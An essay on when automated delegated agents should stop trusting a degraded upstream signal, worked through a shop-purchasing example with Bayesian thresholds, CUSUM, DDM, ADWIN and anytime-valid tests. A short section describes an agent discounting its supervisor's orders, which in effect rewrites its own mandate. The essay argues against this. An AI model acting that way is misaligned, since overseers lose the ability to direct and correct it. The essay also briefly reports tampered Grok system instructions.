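# When an Automated Agent Should Stop Relying on a Signal That Has Degraded

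## How a signal can go bad while an agent still follows it

Firms and individuals increasingly leave routine decisions to software that reorders a shop's stock, trades shares for a fund or answers research questions by querying databases. Each of these programs is a delegated agent, a system authorized to act for a person or firm without getting approval for each step. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on the governance of such systems, defines a delegated agent as one to which a principal has transferred a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, while keeping the authority recorded in a mandate. A trading program that runs all night without asking anyone is still delegated, because the paper reserves the word "autonomous" for agents with no mandate. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework written at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026)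 add that delegation assigns responsibility along with the task, so that somebody stays accountable for the result.

These agents act mostly on upstream signals, meaning information they do not produce themselves. The shop's program bases its purchases on a demand forecast from an outside model, and the trading program follows a price feed. A signal degrades when it supports the agent's decisions less well than it used to, whatever the cause. The same fault can therefore degrade a signal for one agent but not for another. For example, a ten-second delay makes a price feed useless to a high-speed trader but doesn't matter to a pension fund that rebalances once a month.

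A signal can fail silently, arriving in its normal form with no error message even though its content is wrong. This is harder to notice than a dead feed or a query that returns an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) looked for such failures in 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another). They sent each API a plain query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, marked as a success. In one case the count was 691 times too large. Including other faults, such as pages of results cut short without notice, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent failure.

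Safeguards often cover only obvious failures. During an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, a subsystem that supplies account data began returning invalid responses to the customer support site. Engineers had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if its responses were unsuccessful, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The invalid responses did not count as unsuccessful, so the site acted on them and blocked legitimate customers.

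### Causes

A signal can degrade simply because its data stops being updated. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, describes a table behind the Google Play app store that had not been updated for six months. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. A machine-learning system adjusts to stale data and keeps working reasonably well while its quality declines, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Checking the age of the data is the natural defence, but the result of that check can also become out of date. Before the Amazon outage, a program checked that its network plan was newer than the one in force, but was then delayed. During the delay a second program put a still newer plan in place, and the outage began when the first program overwrote that plan without checking again.

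Corrupted data arrive on time but with the wrong contents. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, traced its outage of November 18 to a file containing duplicate rows from one of its own databases. The file feeds a model that scores each visit to estimate whether it comes from a bot. Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing software. The newer version hit a size limit and returned error pages. The older one showed no errors but gave every visit a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

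A signal can go bad because the world has changed, even when the data are accurate and current. The grocery delivery service Instacart used a model to predict whether a given store would have a given item. In March 2020 shoppers stripped the shelves, and a metric the company used to evaluate the model dropped from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). The metric dropped without any component breaking, because the model had learned from several weeks of shopping that no longer resembled current shopping. Instacart also cited supply-chain disruption and labour shortages, which made stock levels change faster than the model could follow. Retraining on at most ten days of data, along with more frequent scoring and some tuning, brought the metric back to about 85% by June.

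When the signal is another model's output, the supplier can replace that model without changing the name that programs use to call it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses release notes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show that the model behind the name deepseek-chat changed over ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published those changes, whereas Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that nobody discloses with a version and a date. They found that only two of nine developers publish a list of which dated version each general name currently points to.

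Undisclosed changes to a model are harder to count than disclosed ones. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 language-model endpoints for more than four months and tracked the probabilities returned for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, though no supplier confirmed any particular one. Some may have been improvements, but even an improvement can harm an agent's performance if its owner tuned it to the old model's habits.

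In manipulation, unlike the cases above, somebody chooses the bad signal. Chauvin and colleagues recall that in 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times received a version with altered standing instructions. The developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. An outsider can do similar damage without access to the system. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that fraudsters change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to honest ones. A monitor that compares today's inputs with last month's will therefore detect nothing unusual.

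### Sudden, gradual and intermittent degradation

Machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" to mean a change over time in the patterns a model has to predict, and they classify drifts by how the new pattern replaces the old. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures this transition by the number of data points that pass before the new pattern is established. In a sudden drift, the pattern changes at one identifiable moment, as when a piece of equipment fails. Recent results then differ clearly from earlier ones, and a simple check for whether recent errors exceed a limit will usually detect the change.

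*Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) distinguishes two forms of gradual degradation. Bad readings may appear among good ones and slowly become more frequent, or every reading may slip a little further each week. Early on, the stray bad readings are easy to mistake for random noise, and the slippage shows only over a long period. Solozobov similarly notes that a gradual change can stay below an alert threshold for an extended period. A rule that compares this week with last week may never fire. It needs a fixed reference from when the signal was known to be good, and a way to add up small shortfalls.

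A signal can also degrade intermittently. Cloudflare's database rebuilt the faulty file every five minutes, and each new copy was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar but slower problem in spring 2026 with its programming tool, Claude Code. Several changes had each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. User complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and the company's own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Averaging over good and bad periods hides this pattern. A rule that trusts the signal again after one good reading also handles it badly, because the agent can resume relying on the signal just before the next bad period.

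### Responses, and the two errors

If the shop's purchasing program has some reason to doubt its forecast, it can continue as before. It can give the forecast less weight, for instance by ordering half the usual quantity or averaging the forecast with last month's sales. It can check the forecast by requesting it again or consulting another source before it buys. It can stop following the forecast and do something else, or do nothing. Or it can escalate, which means passing the decision and the evidence to a person before going on.

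Dip and colleagues base the choice between these responses on how certain the evidence is. They put the decision in the harness, the ordinary program code that runs a language model's queries. The harness releases a result that passes its checks and repeats the query once if the result fails. After a second failure, it withholds the result if the broken rule is one that every correct API must satisfy, and attaches a warning if the rule is only a regularity learned from past data. Tomašev and colleagues base the choice on whether anyone can undo the consequences. A failure in a reversible task can lead to automatic reassignment, while a failure in an irreversible and critical one calls for immediate termination or a human decision. The two criteria are compatible. Weak evidence might justify holding back a truckload of fresh fish but not a draft order that somebody will read tomorrow.

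The cause of the degradation also matters, mostly because it affects which checks work. Repeating a query helps when the fault clears within a call or two. It doesn't help when a filter is being ignored, because the query returns the same wrong number every time, or when a forecast is wrong because conditions have changed since it was made.

Any stopping rule can make an agent stop too late or too early. An agent that stops too late keeps losing by acting on a bad signal during the detection delay, which is the time or number of decisions between the start of the degradation and the alert. For Google Play's stale table, the delay was up to six months. An agent that stops too early has reacted to a false alarm, an alert when the signal has not degraded, and it misses gains that the signal would have brought. Those missed gains are harder to see because accounts don't record purchases that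 never happened.

During the Amazon outage, an automatic safeguard stopped relying on healthy machines too early because the upstream signal it followed, a health test, had itself degraded. The safeguard tests the machines that distribute network traffic and takes any unhealthy one out of service. During the recovery, it began testing through new servers whose own network connections were not yet complete, so some tests failed on machines that were working properly. Results alternated between failure and success, so the system removed healthy machines and then put them back. Later it removed capacity in whole zones, leaving some customers with too little to carry their load. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off the automatic removal.

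For a given quality of evidence, a more sensitive rule detects degradation sooner but raises more false alarms. Solozobov adds that repeated false alarms wear down, over time, the trust of the people who have to respond to them. Caution can also leave tasks unanswered when the alarms are correct. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, the harness that Dip and colleagues built cut the share of wrong answers from 24.6% to 3.3%, but it answered only 67% of the tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

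### Evidence and instructions

Every signal discussed so far has been evidence. A price, forecast or search result describes the world, and an agent may reasonably trust it less as its record of accuracy gets worse. A supervisor's order to stop buying is an instruction, which binds the agent because of who gave it. The order doesn't describe anything, so it can't become less accurate. The sensible doubts about it are whether it is genuine, whether the sender had the authority to give it, and what the sender meant.

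An agent that treats an order as evidence, and gives it less weight because earlier orders turned out badly, is in effect rewriting its own mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines the behaviour that a mandate allows independently of the agent's own policy, which rules this out. Unthinking obedience is also risky. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberation. They argue that in a long chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding at the top travel all the way down. They propose that the agent question the instruction or ask a person to verify it, which differs from quietly discounting it. Doubt about an agent's own overseer therefore needs to be handled differently from doubt about a price.

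### The running example

The shop's purchasing program is simple enough to use for calculations. Each time the forecast recommends a batch of stock, the agent either buys it or does nothing. The forecast is right 90% of the time when healthy and 60% when degraded, close to Instacart's 93% and 61%. Its format is the same in both states, so the agent cannot tell from the forecast which state it is in. The outcome, whether the batch sold, comes later.

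Buying a batch that sells earns 1, buying one that doesn't sell loses c, and not buying gives 0. If c = 3, an unsold batch loses three times what a sold one earns. Even the degraded forecast is right more often than not, but whether it is still worth following depends on c. The loss is small for tinned tomatoes, which the shop can sell next month instead, but could be several times the profit for fresh fish.

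## When stopping pays

If the forecast is right with probability p, buying on the forecast earns p − c(1 − p) on average, while doing nothing earns 0. So buying is better when p exceeds the break-even accuracy, c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the break-even accuracy is 50%. The agent should keep buying even if it is certain that the forecast has degraded, because a forecast that is right 60% of the time still earns 0.2 per purchase. A healthy forecast earned 0.8, so the shop has good reason to look for a better one while the agent keeps buying. With c = 3, the break-even accuracy is 75%. A healthy forecast then earns 0.6 per purchase and a degraded one loses 0.6, so whether the agent should buy depends on which one it has.

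The same formula applies to a language model that can answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t, with one point for a right answer, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and no points for "I don't know". (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as in the shop's case.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version and warns that the incentive does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right. Models also apply thresholds inexactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%, which makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. When given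 an explicit threshold, it gave its own confidence about two-thirds of the proper weight. A firm that wants an exact threshold is safer computing it in the harness.

### The probability of degradation

The agent can use past outcomes to estimate the probability q that the forecast has degraded. The forecast's expected accuracy is then 0.9 − 0.3q. With c = 3, the break-even accuracy is 75%, so the agent should stop once q passes 50%. With c = 5, it is 83%, so the agent should stop once q passes 22%.

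The agent updates q after each outcome using Bayes' rule. A degraded forecast leads to an unsold batch 40% of the time and a healthy forecast does so 10% of the time, so an unsold batch multiplies the odds of degradation by 4. A sale multiplies them by 2/3 (60% divided by 90%). If q starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, three unsold batches in a row raise the odds to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%, and a fourth raises the probability to 72%. It takes between three and four sales to cancel the effect of one unsold batch.

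| Loss on an unsold batch (c) | Break-even accuracy | Stop when q passes | Unsold batches in a row before stopping, from q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never | never |
| 2 | 67% | 78% | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 3 |
| 8 | 89% | 4% | 1 |

This calculation assumes the forecast has been either good or bad all along, so the agent is slow to detect degradation that begins later. After twenty straight sales, q is so close to zero that it would take ten unsold batches in a row to bring it back above 50%. The agent can correct for this by raising q slightly before each update. If a healthy forecast has a 1% chance of degrading at each step, the agent first replaces q with q + 0.01(1 − q) and then applies Bayes' rule. With this change, q never falls much below 2%, however many batches sell, and three unsold batches in a row raise it to 69%.

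### Looking beyond the next purchase

The thresholds in the table compare one purchase with none. An agent that will face the same choice tomorrow has more to consider.

The one-step threshold is a little too low for an agent that learns only by buying. If the shop doesn't buy a batch, it never learns whether the batch would have sold. When c = 3 and q = 55%, slightly above the threshold, one more purchase loses 0.06 on average but has a 73.5% chance of ending in a sale. A sale would lower q to 45%, where each later purchase earns about 0.06. The trial is therefore worth about 0.045 for every later purchase it makes possible, and it pays for itself if the shop has at least two more batches to decide on. Ordering a small trial batch provides much of the same information with less at risk.

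The source may also recover, so the agent needs a rule for resuming as well as one for stopping. If a degraded forecast has a 5% chance of recovering in each period, and no new fault appears, a q of 72% falls below 50% after eight periods without any new evidence. Dai, Zhang and Zhu (2010), in *Trend Following Trading Under a Regime Switching Model*, studied a trader in a market that alternates between rising and falling phases the trader can't observe. The trader estimates the probability of a rising phase from past prices, and the best times to buy and sell are given by two separate threshold curves for that probability.

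Switching costs push the two thresholds apart. Suppose stopping and resuming each cost 1, and the agent expects either change to last ten decisions. With c = 3, it should stop only when q is above 58% and resume only when q is below 42%. Between those values, it should continue what it is already doing. *Trading VIX Futures under Mean Reversion with Regime Switching* (2016) finds the same pattern in contracts on expected stock-market volatility, where higher transaction costs widen the range of prices in which the trader waits.

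Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for stopping, provided that c includes everything an error can destroy. If each unsold batch also carried a 2% chance of bankrupting the shop, and the shop's future profits were worth 100, the expected loss per error, c, would rise from 3 to 5 and the threshold would fall from 50% to 22%. The case for a trial purchase would also weaken, since the trial itself could ruin the shop. An irreversible stop raises the threshold. Cancelling the forecaster's contract on a false alarm gives up all the later gains from a healthy forecast, so the agent should require stronger evidence to cancel than to pause.

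### Shiryaev's problem

In the 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev formalized the question of when to raise an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the problem. An observer sees a series of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown moment. The chance of a change is the same at every step, the measurements are otherwise independent, and the observer knows both the old distribution and the new one. The goal is to find the rule with the shortest average detection delay that keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below a limit α.

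Shiryaev proved that the best rule raises the alarm when the probability that a change has occurred, updated as above with the allowance for new changes, first reaches a fixed threshold. The proof assigns a penalty of 1 to each step of delay and λ to a false alarm. The current probability q contains everything in the past measurements that bears on the future, so the best action depends on q alone. The expected penalty for stopping is λ(1 − q), which falls linearly to zero as q approaches 1. The expected penalty for continuing is a concave function of q and is still positive at q = 1. The values of q at which stopping has the lower expected penalty therefore form a single interval ending at 1, and the threshold is the lower end of that interval.

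A threshold of 1 − α always keeps false alarms within the limit α. For example, if α is 5%, the agent stops only when q is at least 95%, so at most 5% of its stops are false. This threshold is usually stricter than necessary because q tends to jump past it. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), finding the threshold that meets the limit exactly usually takes numerical calculation.

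When the change is large, reducing false alarms adds relatively little delay. In one set of simulations, Veeravalli and Banerjee shifted the average of the measurements by one standard deviation. Cutting the false-alarm probability about a hundredfold, from 5.9% to 0.056%, roughly doubled the average delay, from 8.9 steps to 18.6. For the shop's forecast, their formula implies that each tenfold cut adds about seven decisions to the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect. When the average moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the alarm in their example took about 500 measurements, and the change could not be seen in a plot of the data.

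Someone still has to set the limit α, and a conventional figure such as 5% can be a poor choice. With c = 3 and a threshold of 95%, the shop would keep buying at q = 80%, losing an average of 0.36 per purchase. Such a high threshold makes sense when a false alarm does a lot of harm, for example because the stop is permanent. It is far too high for a stop that the agent can undo the next day.

### Continue, inspect or repair

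Factory operators faced this problem long before software agents did, because a machine can slip out of adjustment without visible sign and the operator sees only the items it makes. In *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, Girshick and Rubin (1952) modelled a production process with four states, two of them repair states, and derived equations for the most profitable policy.

The form of that policy depends on what the operator can observe. Breiman (1962), in *A Model for Quality Control*, considered a machine whose operator checks every item. He proved that the best policy is either to stop the machine when the probability that it is in its bad state crosses a single threshold, or never to stop it. The second case resembles the shop with c = 1, where even a bad forecast is worth following.

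Taylor (1965), in *Statistical Control of a Bernoulli Process*, worked out a numerical case close to the running example. The machine has a 2% chance of failing before each item. It makes 99% good items when healthy and 80% after it fails. A defective item costs 0.60 and a repair costs 1. The best threshold is 70%, which results in about a quarter of repairs being made to healthy machines. A rule with fewer of these false alarms would leave failed machines running for longer. The average cost is 4.2 per hundred items, compared with at least 6.7 for repairs at fixed intervals and 2.6 for an operator who always knew the machine's state. Taylor also showed that the operator can apply this rule by counting. The operator ignores the first item after a repair. If the next 14 are all good, the operator repairs at the first defect after that. If one of the 14 is defective, the operator waits for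 a second defect before repairing.

Inspection becomes a separate choice when the operator must pay to see outcomes. *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1968) models an operator who can produce without looking, pay to inspect an item and so learn the machine's true state, or repair the machine. Ross proved that with two machine states the best policy needs at most three cut-off points. It can therefore have four regions as q rises: produce, inspect, produce again, and repair. This is one more than the intuitive sequence of produce, inspect and repair. All four regions occur in his example, where producing an item on a bad machine costs 4, an inspection costs 6, a repair costs 10, and the machine has a 10% chance of failing per period. With eight periods to go, the best policy is to produce when q is below 40.4%, inspect up to 48.9%, produce again up to 52.1%, and repair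 above that. Between 48.9% and 52.1%, the cheapest plan is to make one more item without looking and repair the machine in the next period.

Girshick and Rubin claimed that three regions were enough in a related model, where an inspection may give only partial information. Ross notes that this was wrong and credits the first counterexample to another paper Taylor published in 1965. Ross (1971), the journal version, repeats that the three-region structure can fail. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976) found that a policy also needs at most four regions for machines with more than two states, under certain conditions on how they deteriorate. The second "produce" band is narrow in Ross's example, so an agent designed with three regions would probably lose little there, but more suspicion does not always call for a more drastic response.

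A delegated agent inspects a signal by escalating to a person, whose time costs money but who can tell it more about the signal's state before it acts. Suppose a review costs the shop 1.5, reveals the forecast's true state, and stays valid for the next ten decisions. With c = 3, following the forecast for all ten earns 6 − 12q on average. Paying for the review, and then following the forecast only if it is healthy, earns 6(1 − q) − 1.5. The agent should therefore follow the forecast when q is below 25%, escalate between 25% and 75%, and stop without asking above 75%. The middle range shrinks as the review becomes more expensive, and disappears when the review costs 3. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives the same kind of rule for doctors, who should test above one probability of disease and treat without testing above a higher one.

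The comparison with machines has limits. In the maintenance models, a repair returns the machine to its good state, but an agent that stops following a forecast hasn't repaired anything. Getting the supplier to fix the forecast, or switching to a sound one, is closer to a repair. A human reviewer can also be mistaken, unlike Ross's inspection. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* allows for this with imperfect inspections. In another of Taylor's examples, an operator who suspects a failure always orders an examination first and pays for a repair only if the machine has failed. The best threshold was again 70%, but profit hardly changed between 40% and 80%, because a false alarm cost only the examination.

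### When nobody knows the priors or the costs

The rule tolerates fairly rough estimates of the chance of degradation and the cost of an unsold batch, which a shop manager is unlikely to know exactly. With c = 3, an agent that starts from a 10% chance of degradation instead of 1% stops after two unsold batches in a row instead of four, and one that starts from 0.1% stops after five. Mistaking c for 2 or 5 when it is really 3 moves the threshold to 78% or 22%, but changes the stopping time by only one batch. In Taylor's first example, moving the threshold from 70% to 60% or 80% raised costs by less than 1%. Such errors add little cost because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold.

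That tolerance disappears near the ends of the range. At c = 8, the agent should stop after one unsold batch, and at c = 9 even the healthy forecast only breaks even. The size of the degradation also matters. For c = 3, if the degraded forecast were right 70% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold would rise from 50% to 75%, and the agent would stop only after six unsold batches in a row. If the degraded forecast were right more than 75% of the time, the agent should never stop. It is therefore probably better to improve the estimate of the degraded signal's accuracy before improving the prior.

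Ross estimates the chance of degradation from records of past inspections. If the signal was checked 20 times, each time thirty decisions after it was last known to be good, and was still good in 15 of those checks, the estimate is about 1% per decision. Without records, he starts from a range of possible rates and updates that range along with q.

A worst-case rule needs no prior. The crudest version assumes that the signal has already degraded. With c = 3, the agent would never buy, and would give up 0.6 per purchase while the forecast was healthy. Detection theory instead takes the worst case over the timing of the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the probability of a false alarm has no definite value without a probability distribution for the time of the change. The designer therefore fixes the average time between false alarms on a healthy signal, say 500 decisions, and looks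 for the rule with the shortest detection delay when the change comes at the worst moment. The best-known solution is CUSUM, a running total of the evidence, which is exactly optimal under one such criterion.

The worst-case approach still needs a description of the healthy and degraded signals, and the acceptable rate of false stops still depends on their consequences. One false stop in 500 decisions is a sensible allowance for a shop that can resume buying the next morning, but a poor one for a shop that has to renegotiate a contract each time.

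## Detecting degradation when outcomes are known

Suppose the shop learns whether each batch sold before the agent decides on the next one. The agent can then judge the forecast by its errors, but it must distinguish a degraded forecast from a sound one that has made errors by chance. Detection methods differ in how much information they require in advance and in their guarantees about false alarms.

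### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954 as a tool for factory quality control. The agent keeps a score that starts at zero. After each outcome, it divides the outcome's probability under a degraded forecast by its probability under a healthy one, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. As in the Bayesian update, the ratio is 4 for an unsold batch, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, and 2/3 for a sale, which subtracts 0.41. If the score would fall below zero, the agent sets it to zero. The agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold, here ln 1000, or about 6.9.

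Suppose the score is at zero and the next eight batches are unsold, sold, unsold, unsold, sold, unsold, unsold, unsold. The score after each batch is 1.39, 0.98, 2.37, 3.75, 3.35, 4.73, 6.12, 7.51, and the agent stops at the eighth batch. Five unsold batches in a row would also have been just enough to make it stop.

The method works because the score tends to fall while the forecast is healthy and rise once it has degraded, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. The score changes by −0.23 per decision on average with a healthy forecast and by +0.31 with a degraded one. The floor at zero prevents a long healthy period from delaying detection. Without it, 200 healthy decisions would take the score to about −45, and it would then take about 145 decisions with a degraded forecast to return to zero.

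With the threshold at ln 1000, a healthy forecast runs for at least 1,000 decisions on average before a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) sets out the argument, which comes from the mathematician Gary Lorden. It treats the agent as starting a new test at every decision, with each test adding up the evidence since its own start, with no floor. CUSUM raises its alarm when the first of these tests would. On a healthy forecast, each test's likelihood ratio averages 1 at every step, so any one test has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. Lorden proved that, with this limit on each test, the average wait for the first alarm is at least 1,000 decisions.

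The detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise after the change (6.9/0.31), or about 22 decisions. With c = 3, the shop loses about 13 in that time.

In 1971 Lorden also introduced the worst-case criterion under which CUSUM is optimal. This criterion is the longest average detection delay over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as γ, the required average time to a false alarm, grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, provided the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm equal to γ.

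With a threshold of ln 1000, a standard approximation puts the shop's average time to a false alarm near 9,000 decisions, because each unsold batch raises the score by such a large step that it usually overshoots the threshold. If an average of 1,000 decisions is acceptable, the shop could lower the threshold to about 4.7, which would reduce the detection delay to about 15 decisions.

Xie and colleagues call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful history before the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios from all possible starting points, while CUSUM takes the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Shiryaev–Roberts detects late changes sooner on average, but that CUSUM is better for early ones.

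In practice, the bigger weakness is probably that CUSUM needs both error rates in advance. If the forecast falls to 70% accuracy instead of 60%, the score rises by only 0.13 per decision and the alarm takes around 50 decisions. Above about 77% accuracy, the score tends to fall. That suits the shop when c = 3, because buying is still profitable at 77%. But when c = 5, a forecast that is right 80% of the time loses money, and this CUSUM would detect it only by chance. So the designer should choose the "degraded" accuracy from the break-even point rather than guess how bad a typical fault will be.

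### DDM and ADWIN

Other detectors estimate the error rates as they go. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) designed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) for models that learn from a stream of examples. After i outcomes, the method computes the error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It records the model's best performance as p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. The model reaches the warning level when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min, and the drift level when it exceeds p_min + 3s_min.

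At the warning level, the system starts storing new examples but keeps using the old model. If the error rate then falls back below that level, the system discards those examples. At the drift level, it replaces the old model with one trained on the examples stored since the warning. A purchasing agent that can't retrain its forecasting model could instead halve its orders at the warning level and stop ordering at the drift level.

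DDM reacts more slowly the longer the forecast has been working well, because p is the average error rate over the whole record. If the shop's forecast has an error rate of exactly 10% for 500 outcomes and exactly 40% from then on, the warning comes about 23 decisions after the change and the drift alarm about 48 decisions after it. If the change comes after 5,000 outcomes instead, the drift alarm takes about 144 decisions.

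ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this by discarding old outcomes when the signal changes. *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes the method. ADWIN keeps a window of recent outcomes and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at every possible split. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the signal is stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length.

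The basic version requires a difference of at least √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)) between parts with n₀ and n₁ outcomes. Here n is the window's total length, m is n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), and δ caps the probability of a false cut at each step. The smaller part limits m, so a long healthy record hardly slows detection.

| Detector | What it must know | Delay after 500 healthy outcomes | Delay after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
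| CUSUM, threshold ln 1000 | both error rates | 22 | 22 |
| DDM, drift level | neither | 48 | 144 |
| ADWIN, δ = 5% | neither | 68 | 73 |

These delays were not measured at equal false-alarm rates. DDM's levels don't guarantee anything about the time to a false alarm, and a lucky early stretch can set its record too low. ADWIN's formula is conservative, allowing for any pattern of errors. Pears and Sakthithasan report that a detector based on random samples of past data gave fewer false detections than ADWIN with much less computation, and found real changes about as well. CUSUM's lead in the table still shows how much it helps to know what a healthy and a degraded forecast look like.

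### Testing only for harmful changes

DDM and ADWIN can raise an alarm over a change too small to matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests whether a model's expected loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss can be any measure with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

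Their test computes an upper bound on the model's original loss from a sample collected before deployment. After each new outcome, it computes a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If both bounds hold, an alarm is always correct, so giving each bound a 2.5% chance of failing keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

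The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, a property statisticians call "anytime-valid". An ordinary confidence bound holds for one sample size chosen in advance, so an agent that recomputes it after every outcome adds a new chance of error each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with 1,000 sequences of 1,000 outcomes, using an ordinary bound with a nominal error rate of 10%. The share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%, but stayed below 10% with their own bound.

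One experiment tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits by giving it distorted ones. Only one distortion, shifting and tilting the digits, consistently pushed the error rate past a 10-point tolerance, though it looks harmless to a person. In another experiment, which used photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A detector that responds to any change in the images could have raised alarms over the milder distortions too.

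The method allows a fixed limit, and the natural one for the shop is the break-even error rate, which is 25% when c = 3. But the average error rate since deployment is a poor guide when degradation starts late. After 1,000 decisions with 10% errors, the forecast could run at 40% errors for another 1,000 before the average reached 25%. The shop would lose about 600 over those later decisions, even if the agent knew the average exactly.

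As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose Lorden's construction, which starts a new test at every decision and stops when any of them fires. If each test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the combined procedure guarantees only that the average number of decisions before a false alarm is at least 20. Raising that average to 1,000 requires a limit of 0.1% per test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector from confidence bounds and finds that its delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the original test to streams in which many outcomes are missing.

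### Ever giving a false alarm, or giving one rarely

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than limiting the average time between false alarms. If CUSUM runs long enough on a healthy forecast, it will raise a false alarm. A test with a 5% lifetime limit has at least a 95% chance of never raising one, so its average time to a false alarm is infinite.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also points out that a guarantee on only the average time to a false alarm allows false alarms to bunch at the start. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at once half the time and otherwise waits 2,000 decisions averages about 1,000. CUSUM has a stronger guarantee. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) bound the chance of an early false alarm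 for a family of detectors that includes CUSUM. With the threshold at ln 1000, the chance of a false alarm in the first m decisions is at most m/1000, or 5% in the first 50.

The lifetime guarantee slows detection because, to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% forever, the detector needs more evidence for changes that start later. Saha and Ramdas show that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. With their suggested weights and the shop's two error rates, each tenfold increase in that time adds about ten decisions to the delay. The extra delay is worth accepting only if a stop is hard to undo.

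Both guarantees can fail when errors depend on one another. If a shop forecasts the coming week's sales every day, consecutive outcomes share six of their seven days, so one bad weekend counts against several forecasts. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, simulated a more extreme case, in which forecasts looked 96 steps ahead and consecutive outcomes shared 95 of those steps. Nothing was wrong with the forecasts, so any alarm was false. A related anytime-valid test should have raised an alarm in no more than about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when outcomes were independent, but in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee.

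Han and colleagues also found that monitoring a model's errors can miss a change if the model keeps correcting itself. Their adaptive model adjusted to a sustained change within one forecast horizon, so its errors soon looked normal again, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. An agent that adjusts a supplier's forecasts should therefore score the raw forecasts as well as the corrected ones.

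### Watching hundreds of signals

Suppose the shop's agent follows separate forecasts for 300 products and makes one decision a day on each. If each CUSUM guarantees an average of only 1,000 days before a false alarm, there could be 300 false alarms in 1,000 days, or nearly one every three days. Raising the threshold to ln 300,000, or 12.6, restores the guarantee of 1,000 days for the whole shop, but it also raises the detection delay for each product from 22 days to about 40.

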